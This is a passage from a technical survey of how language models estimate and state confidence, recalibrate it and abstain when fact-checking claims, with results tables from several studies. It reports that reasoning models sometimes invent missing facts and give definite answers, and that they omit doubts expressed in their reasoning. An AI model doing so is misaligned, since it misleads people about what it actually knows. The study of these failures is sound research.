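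Considering an alternative helps when the result could count against the answer. A model that tries to recall the senator's vote in a different way may come up with a conflicting date, and its confidence should then fall. A model doesn't need special training to do this. When Yoon and colleagues added three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning to the prompt, the calibration error of GLM-4, an ordinary model, fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than its length.

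### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before it starts reasoning or after it has answered. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that these are estimates of different things:

> confidence before reasoning = P(correct | question)
>
> confidence after reasoning = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

In the earlier example, the model calculated the growth of a city's budget correctly in seven runs out of ten. Before reasoning, the right confidence is 70% in every run. After reasoning, if the model can tell correct runs from incorrect ones, its confidence should be close to 100% in the seven correct runs and close to zero in the other three.

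CALIBER trains a model to state both numbers. The model writes several answers to each question. The target for the first number is the share of those answers that are correct, and the target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is correct and 0 if not. For each number, the model receives a reward of 1 minus the squared distance from the target, in addition to rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

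Finlay and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems. The table gives the calibration error of its confidence after reasoning, and the accuracy of the CALIBER version:

| Questions | Accuracy | Before this training | Rewarded only for correct answers | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 78% | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
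| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38% | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 |

CALIBER did much better than the other two versions on every test, but its error was ten times larger on SimpleQA than on maths. The maths error is somewhat understated, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which version of the model to report.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers made its calibration worse outside maths. On GPQA, the model trained this way had a Brier score of 0.609 and was wrong 61% of the time. These figures would be this close if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved calibration, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the training data.

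On the three unfamiliar datasets, CALIBER's confidence rose by an average of 5 points after reasoning when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small, so the model's confidence only partly distinguished its good reasoning from its bad. Matching each number to its own target still helped. Swapping the targets raised the error on SimpleQA to 0.529, although it slightly lowered the error on maths, to 0.024.

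### Rescaling with labelled claims

Recalibration leaves the model alone and converts its confidence with a formula fitted on labelled claims. The simplest version is temperature scaling, which needs a probability for every label:

> rescaled probability = (probability of the label)^(1/T) / Σ (probability of each label)^(1/T)

A value of T above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a value below 1 sharpens them. If a model gives "supported" 0.90, "refuted" 0.08 and "not enough information" 0.02, setting T = 2 changes these to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The order of the labels never changes, so the verdict and the accuracy stay the same. Researchers try different values of T on labelled examples and keep the one that works best. This T is separate from the temperature setting that controls how random a model's generated text is.

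Most software for temperature scaling expects logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) showed that entering stated probabilities instead distorts them. With three labels and T = 1, a stated 100% becomes 58%. Taking the logarithm of each probability first avoids this, and the formula above includes that step.

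Tests of the corrected method used three models, now long out of date, to label the sentiment of film reviews, the emotion in short texts and the intent of spoken requests. The calibration error fell in all 18 tests. For Mixtral on emotions, it fell from 16.9 points to 4.9. Choosing among six emotions is more like choosing a verdict label than answering trivia is, but none of the tests involved fact-checking.

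Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, needs only one confidence per verdict and fits two numbers:

> log-odds of being right = a × log-odds of the stated confidence + b

In the 100 verdicts used earlier to explain calibration error, the model was right on 80% of those it gave 95% confidence and 65% of those it gave 60%. The best fit is a = 0.30 and b = 0.50, which turns 95% into 80% and 60% into 65%. A stated confidence of 80% on a new verdict would be adjusted to 71%. Without b, the formula could only move every confidence towards 50% or every confidence away from it, so it couldn't lower 95% and raise 60%.

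Recalibration reduces the calibration error on these 100 verdicts to zero, but fitting two numbers to two groups always does that, so a fair test needs claims that weren't used in the fit. The Brier score improves only from 0.20 to 0.19, and AUROC stays at 0.59 because the ranking doesn't change.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can also change which answers get high confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model according to its answer and its stated confidence p:

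> reward = 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

If the model has a 70% chance of being right and states confidence p, its expected reward is 1.4p − p². This is highest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.49. Stating 100% confidence would reduce it to 0.40. The maximum rises with the chance of being right, so the model is also rewarded for better answers.

On five sets of factual questions, the results were:

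| Version | Exactly right | Calibration error | Wrong answers with over 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Trained with the reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

A model that always stated 27% would also do well in the last column. But in a related test, where the trained model was right 35.8% of the time, its Brier score was 0.166, better than the 0.230 that a constant confidence of 35.8% would have scored. Its confidence therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Unlike fitting a temperature, which anyone with labelled claims can do, training requires access to the model's weights.

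### Elaborate systems and simple baselines

The one study with verdict labels is *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026). Its system retrieves Wikipedia passages, has a model with 8 billion parameters write 16 verdicts, and uses a separate classifier to check them against the passages. A logistic formula then calculates a confidence from seven signals, including the classifier's score and the share of the 16 verdicts that agree. Dixit and Pandey fitted the formula on 10,000 claims from VitaminC. If the confidence is below 60%, the verdict becomes "uncertain", which counts as "not enough information".

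Their results on FEVER were:

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, zero-shot | 69.5% | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| R2VC without the logistic formula | 77.5% | 0.031 | 0.161 |
| Full R2VC | 84.7% | 0.013 | 0.083 |

The elaborate system without its formula was more accurate than the plain model but worse calibrated. Adding the formula lowered its calibration error, but only to half a point below the plain model's.

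There are good reasons to distrust these figures. On VitaminC, Dixit and Pandey report 99.78% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.008 and a Brier score of 0.073. If all three describe the same answers, the first two imply a Brier score of at most about 0.012. Each of the first three additions to the plain model raises accuracy by exactly 2.00 points on VitaminC and 1.69 on FEVER, which is very unlikely in real measurements. The appendix marks some values in other tables as placeholders. Recalibration of verdict labels is therefore still largely untested here.

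Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, studied statements that models make in their own answers. They split each answer into claims of at most 15 words and gave each claim its own confidence, based on the model's assessment of it and on how often it recurred in other answers. They then rescaled the result. This is close to a true-or-false verdict, except that the model wrote the claim. The calibration errors on TriviaQA were:

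| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Logistic | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.200 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.123 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.142 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.232 | 0.006 |

The first three methods score whole answers, so their comparison with the claim-by-claim method isn't exact. Temperature scaling beat the claim-by-claim method for three of the four models, and uncorrected confidence also beat it for Llama and Mistral. Abbasli and colleagues write that their method improved on uncorrected confidence for every model, but their table contradicts this.

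The correction that reduced GPT-4o's calibration error to 0.006 also worsened its Brier score (from 0.163 to 0.208) and its AUROC (from 0.765 to 0.623). Its confidence matched its accuracy on average but was a poorer guide to which statements were wrong. Logistic recalibration more than doubled GPT-4o's calibration error, so even a simple formula needs checking on claims that weren't used to fit it.

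On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, temperature scaling gave lower error than the claim-by-claim method for all four models (0.118 versus 0.412 for GPT-4o). Splitting an answer into parts doesn't help if the model is highly confident in the misconception, and many of the claims fact-checkers see are misconceptions.

### New topics, languages and label frequencies

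A recalibration formula can easily fail when new claims differ from the ones used to fit it. Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident on film reviews and needed a temperature of T = 0.64, but was overconfident on spoken requests and needed T = 1.67. Using T = 0.64 on the spoken requests would have made the model more overconfident.

A change of topic could do the same in fact-checking. Dixit and Pandey applied the formula they had fitted on VitaminC to other datasets, and calibration error rose from 0.012 on VitaminC to 0.035 on HoVer, whose claims require several facts. If the figures are reliable, this is a mild deterioration. All these datasets draw on Wikipedia, so the test provides little evidence about political claims or social media posts.

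None of these studies tested whether a formula fitted in one language works in another, but differences in accuracy suggest how large the error could be. In the study by Saju and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was right on 87% of Dutch claims and 50% of Serbian ones. If its stated confidence were similar in both languages, a formula fitted on the Dutch claims would give confidence about 37 points too high on the Serbian ones.

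Label frequencies matter even when the model reacts to each true or false claim exactly as before. Suppose 70% of the claims used for fitting are false, as is common in collections from fact-checkers, and verdicts of "refuted" with 90% confidence really are right 90% of the time. Someone then uses the system on everyday claims, of which only 20% are false. The new odds are

> new odds = old odds × (new odds of a false claim / old odds of a false claim)

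The old odds that a "false" verdict is right are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds that a claim is false fall from 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The new odds for the verdict are 9 × 0.25 / 2.33 = 0.96, so a verdict still labelled 90% certain is right only 49% of the time.

The same formula can correct the confidence if the new share of false claims is known, but it usually isn't. It is safer to label a fresh sample of the claims that the system will handle. This takes many labels, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 verdicts still has a margin of error of about eight points.

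## Abstaining and returning sets of labels

A fact-checking system can abstain when its confidence is low and leave the claim to a person, or it can return several labels that probably include the right one. Both options depend on how reliable the system's confidence estimates are.

### Insufficient evidence and an unsure model

"Not enough information" is a verdict about the evidence, and a model can give it with high confidence. If the only evidence on "Shakira is Canadian" is a list of her albums, that clearly doesn't settle the claim. A model can also have low confidence when the evidence is decisive, for instance because it gets a different percentage each time it repeats the calculation. A fact-checker should look for more evidence in the first case and reread the existing evidence in the second.

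Prompts often merge the two. For example, DeVerna and colleagues defined "not enough information" as too little information "to reliably apply one of the other labels".

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) separates abstaining from the verdict "not enough information". Its system first chooses between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and a separate rule then decides whether to release or withhold the verdict. The system can therefore also withhold a doubtful "not enough information".

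Their confidence formula partly undoes this separation. The system splits a claim into conditions, and a classifier estimates how strongly the evidence supports and contradicts each one. Confidence is the largest gap between the two estimates for any condition. If a claim has a single condition and the evidence is irrelevant to it, both estimates are near zero, and so is the gap. The formula then assigns almost no confidence to "not enough information", even though this is the case where that verdict is most clearly right.

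### Thresholds and the risk-coverage curve

The simplest way to abstain is to set a threshold and withhold every verdict whose confidence falls below it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case by weighing the cost of an error against the cost of rejecting. A system should commit if

> (1 − confidence) × cost of a wrong verdict < cost of abstaining

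If publishing a wrong verdict does five times as much harm as handing the claim to a person, the system should publish a verdict only when its confidence is above 80%. This assumes that the confidence is calibrated.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of claims on which the system commits. It should also raise selective accuracy, the accuracy on those claims. Suppose a system judges 100 claims:

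| Threshold | Verdicts given | Right | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 78 | 100% | 78% | 22% |
| 70% | 80 | 68 | 80% | 85% | 15% |
| 80% | 60 | 54 | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 40% | 95% | 5% |

Risk is the share of committed verdicts that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold, and researchers often summarize it by the area under it, where lower is better. Confidence scores affect the curve only through how they rank the verdicts, so logistic recalibration, which preserves their ranking, doesn't change it.

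Abstaining lowers a model's error rate only if its confidence tracks its accuracy. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for spotting fabricated citations, found that abstaining didn't help one of them. The tool wrongly flagged 5.1% of all genuine citations and 5.6% of those on which it didn't abstain.

Abstaining can raise the error rate on the questions a model still answers. This happened on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, for all six models at the coverage levels Abdaljalil and colleagues list, although they conclude that abstaining sharply reduces risk. GPT-4o mini was wrong on 51.5% of all the questions, but on 54.2% of those it answered at 90% coverage and 56.0% at 80%, so the verdicts it withheld were more often right than those it kept.

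The results on SciFact claims are inconclusive. With the evidence check switched off, the system defaulted to "not enough information" and scored 100% accuracy but a macro F1 of 0.333. With three labels, this is possible only if every test claim had the same official label.

It also makes little sense to compare the selective accuracy of two systems that abstain at different rates. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing them at matched coverage. A model trained to abstain usually has one fixed rate, so the researcher adjusts the other system's threshold until it answers equally often and then compares the errors.

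### Nine models and 5,000 claims

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of abstention in fact-checking. It tested nine models, without evidence, on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. The claims came from 174 fact-checking organizations, which had rated them plainly true or plainly false. Three of the four prompts imitated ordinary users by adding "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" in the claim's own language. The fourth was a long English instruction to act as a professional fact-checker and answer "True", "False" or "Other".

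For the conversational prompts, two people read each answer and classified it in the same three ways. "Other" counted as abstaining. These are the shares of claims on which some of the models committed, calculated from the published counts:

| Model | "True?" | "False?" | "True or false?" | Fact-checker prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64% | 68% | 76% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 40% | 67% | 98% |
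| Llama 2 70B | 52% | 52% | 61% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 50% | 61% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 37% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 44% | 42% | 38% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | not tested | not tested | not tested | 72% |

With the fact-checker prompt, GPT-4o labeled 38% of the claims true or false, abstained on the rest, and was right on 89% of those it labeled. Llama 2 7B labeled up to 88% of the claims and was right on about 60% of those. Since 2,967 of the 5,000 claims are false, a program that always answered "false" would be right 59% of the time.

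Qazi and colleagues also report "abstention-friendly accuracy", which counts every abstention as a success, so a model that never gave a verdict would score 100%. GPT-4o with the fact-checker prompt would score about 96% on this measure and o1-preview scored 88%, although o1-preview gave roughly 1,300 more correct verdicts and only about 365 more wrong ones. An organization with enough staff to check the claims the model abstains on might still prefer GPT-4o, while one that publishes whatever verdicts the model gives would probably prefer o1-preview.

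Abstention also affects some users more than others. Averaged over the conversational prompts, GPT-4 gave a verdict on 48% of the English claims but only 19% of the Hindi ones. Most models also gave verdicts less often on claims about the Global South than on claims about the Global North.

### The Dunning-Kruger comparison

Qazi and colleagues compare their results to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability and skilled people underestimate theirs. They treat selective accuracy as a measure of a model's ability and coverage as a measure of its confidence in that ability. By these measures, Llama 2 7B looks overconfident and GPT-4o looks underconfident.

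These results measure willingness to answer, not stated confidence, because nobody asked the models how likely they were to be right. The "Other" category includes "probably false", "partly true", answers saying that the model can't check recent events, and answers that missed the point. A model that calls a claim partly true may give that answer with high confidence.

Coverage also varied too much between prompts to reflect a model's confidence in its own answers. Mistral 7B committed to a label for 40% of the claims when asked "Is this false?" and for 98% of the same claims with the fact-checker prompt, which told it to answer "True" or "False" only "when absolutely certain". It probably followed the required format and ignored that condition. With "Is this false?", Mistral 7B also committed less often than the larger GPT-4o.

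Small models weren't blind to difficulty either. Llama 2 7B committed on 79% of the English claims and 45% of the Hindi ones.

Part of the pattern follows from how selective prediction works. A system that answers only when it is nearly certain will have high selective accuracy and low coverage, and lowering its threshold will reduce its selective accuracy and raise its coverage. The same well-calibrated model could therefore look modest or overconfident in this comparison, depending on its threshold. Qazi and colleagues found that the larger models were still more accurate on the claims that every model had answered, between 333 and 846 per prompt, but this doesn't show that the larger models were underconfident.

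Qazi and colleagues point out that the one reasoning model, o1-preview, doesn't fit the pattern. It had a selective accuracy of 84% at 72% coverage. On the claims that both it and GPT-4o answered, their accuracy didn't differ significantly, so o1-preview's lower selective accuracy overall probably comes from answering harder claims.

All nine models are long out of date. The test by Pavlíček and colleagues on 300 AVeriTeC claims with evidence provides a more recent comparison, counting "not enough information" as declining to decide:

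| Model | Claims decided | Right when it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 79 | 72% |

The two Qwen models fit the pattern Qazi and colleagues described, with the larger one giving verdicts less often and more accurately. Nemotron is more than three times the size of the smallest model, but it gave verdicts least often and was the least accurate when it did. Even the accuracy gap between the Qwen models may come from the smaller one giving verdicts on more claims. If 22 of the 9B model's 57 least certain verdicts were wrong, withholding those 57 would bring its accuracy level with the 27B model's.

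The value of abstaining also depends on what labels the remaining claims. Pavlíček and colleagues used the multi-role system's verdict whenever it reached one and the 9B model's verdict otherwise. This got 195 claims right, compared with 186 for the 9B model alone and 164 for the multi-role system alone. Asking the 9B model five times and taking the majority verdict got 196 right with a similar amount of compute.

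### GPT-5.4 on 95 claims

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested abstention with a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on 95 claims, 57 of them true. The claims cover subjects such as history, medicine, mathematics and common misconceptions. Three versions had to answer "true" or "false". The fourth, an agent that could search the web and research papers or run code, could also answer "uncertain".

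| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on all claims | Selective accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92 | 3 | 0 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.022 |
| Chain of thought | 92 | 3 | 0 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.015 |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.010 |
| Agent that can abstain | 87 | 2 | 6 | 91.6% | 97.8% | 0.051 |

The agent abstained on six claims (6.3%) and made as many mistakes on the rest as the web search version made on all of them. Abstaining therefore didn't reduce errors on this set of claims compared with searching, although Yang presents it as a useful way to keep accuracy high on the claims the agent answered.

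The agent's calibration error looks bad partly because of how Yang scored the abstentions. An "uncertain" answer counts as wrong, but it keeps the confidence that the agent attached to it. Suppose the agent abstains on six claims and is 80% confident each time that the evidence is too weak. If those answers form a group of their own, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 80 points, and the group adds

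> (6 / 95) × |0 − 0.80| = 0.051

to the calibration error. That would equal the whole published figure, even if the agent were perfectly calibrated on every claim it answered. The actual confidences may have been different, but any confidence above zero counts against an agent that abstains.

The Brier score separates out abstentions more cleanly, because Yang treats "uncertain" as a 50% probability that the claim is true, so each abstention adds 0.25 to the total. Removing the six abstentions lowers the agent's average from 0.039 to 0.024 on the 89 claims it answered, close to the 0.021 for web search. Those claims may have been easier than the full set, so the close scores don't show that the two are equally good.

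Ninety-five claims are too few to tell us much about differences this small. Web search labeled only one more claim correctly than the direct answer did. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 91% to 99% for the direct answer and about 93% to 99% for web search. Even with ten times as many claims, versions this accurate would make only 20 to 30 mistakes each.

The claims were also too easy to be a good test of abstention, since GPT-5.4 got nearly all of them right without looking anything up. Yang notes that five of the six abstentions relied on ordinary web pages and interprets this as caution about weak sources. But most of the other claims relied on web pages too, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

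### Conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, a system can return a set of labels, such as "false or mostly false". Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the sets so that a fixed share of them, say 90%, contain the correct label. The common version, split conformal prediction, works like this with 99 labeled claims:

1. Set aside 99 claims with known labels that played no part in building the system.
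2. Have the model give every label a probability for each claim. The claim's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct label, so a high score means that the model thought the correct label unlikely.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest. Because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, the 90th smallest score is the cut-off.
4. For a new claim, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible label, and keep every label whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

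Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, which means keeping every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new claim, the model gives these probabilities:

| Label | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Mostly false | 0.28 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Half true | 0.16 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Pants on fire | 0.07 | 0.93 | No |
| Mostly true | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |
| True | 0.01 | 0.99 | No |

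The system returns "false", "mostly false" or "half true".

The 90% comes from a counting argument. If the new claim is drawn from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the correct label. This holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated or uninformative, but a worse model produces larger sets. If six labels are equally common and the model's probabilities are unrelated to the correct label, the sets must contain 5.4 labels on average.

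The size of the sets therefore shows how far the model can narrow down the labels. In the TU Delft master's thesis *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Nechita (2026) tried this on more than 10,000 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to January 2026. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B chose among the six ratings in a multiple-choice format, and Nechita compared three ways of calculating the scores.

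Without evidence, the sets reached the 90% target but typically contained both true and false labels, so a reader couldn't use them to judge whether the claim was more likely true or false. Adding PolitiFact's article on the claim to the prompt made the sets much smaller, and Nechita judges them small enough to help a human fact-checker. But a fact-checker who has that article already has the verdict, and the result doesn't show how large the sets would be with only the journalists' evidence. Both models are small and date from 2024, so stronger ones might return smaller sets.

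### What the 90% covers

The guarantee is an average over claims. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are false and 20 are true. If the sets contain the correct label for all 80 false claims but only 10 of the true ones, the method meets its 90% target but fails on half of the true claims. Fact-checkers' collections are lopsided enough for this to happen.

One remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each label, using only claims with that label. A 90% target then requires at least nine claims per label. With exactly nine, the cut-off is the highest of their scores, so the sets may be very large. Guarantees for separate groups, such as languages or topics, have a similar drawback. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that they even out the differences between groups but tend to make the sets larger.

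The guarantee doesn't apply to the small sets alone either. A system might publish a verdict only when the set has a single label and send the other claims to a person. Suppose 60 of 100 claims get a single label and the other 40 get all six. The sets of six always include the right label, so all ten permitted misses may be among the 60 single labels, and only 83% of the published verdicts would then be right.

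It is also an average over possible samples of calibration claims. With a single sample of 99, the share of new sets that contain the correct label will usually be between 83% and 95%. A sample of several thousand narrows this range considerably.

Finally, the counting argument requires the new claims to resemble the old ones. A cut-off calculated on PolitiFact's archive may be too strict or too loose for next year's claims, because the topics change and the model hasn't seen the events in training. The guarantee also covers only agreement with PolitiFact's rating, even when that rating is wrong or debatable.

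### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason for longer mostly abstain less often when they can't answer a question. It tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. For example, one question is about how much medicine to give a dog, and it includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Another model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample.

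To isolate the effect of reasoning, they compared DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The first model in each pair is a reasoning model built from the second, an ordinary model. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average than the ordinary ones. They did worse even on maths and science, which made up much of their training. When key facts were removed from a maths problem, s1.1 sometimes invented the missing facts and solved the problem anyway. A fact-checking model could make the same mistake when checking a claim that a budget grew by 40% against evidence that gives only one year's figure.

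Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate on questions that had answers, but its abstention on questions without answers stayed the same or got worse. The pattern was similar for R1 Distill but mixed for OpenAI's o1. In a separate series of models saved after each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards teach a model to answer definitively because they give no credit for declining. Among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to abstention, which is further evidence that larger models are not always more cautious.

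The models' reasoning often included doubts that the final answer omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally detect when a problem can't be solved but fail to report it. If that holds for claims, the reasoning could give a fact-checker information that the verdict leaves out.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the reasoning model R1-Distill declined to answer far fewer factual questions than the ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B. In the study by Qazi and colleagues, o1-preview gave verdicts on nearly twice as many claims as GPT-4o. Most of its additional verdicts were right, so less abstention isn't always a fault. Every claim in that study was true or false, so it had a correct label, whereas an unanswerable question has no correct answer.

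All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tests used claims labeled "not enough information". Newer training may have changed the pattern, especially if it rewards models for abstaining when they should.

Instructions can help in the meantime. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing the situations in which a model shouldn't answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should have, and needless abstentions increased little. But such an instruction can also fail completely, as Mistral 7B's response to "when absolutely certain" shows, so it needs testing on claims whose right response is already known.
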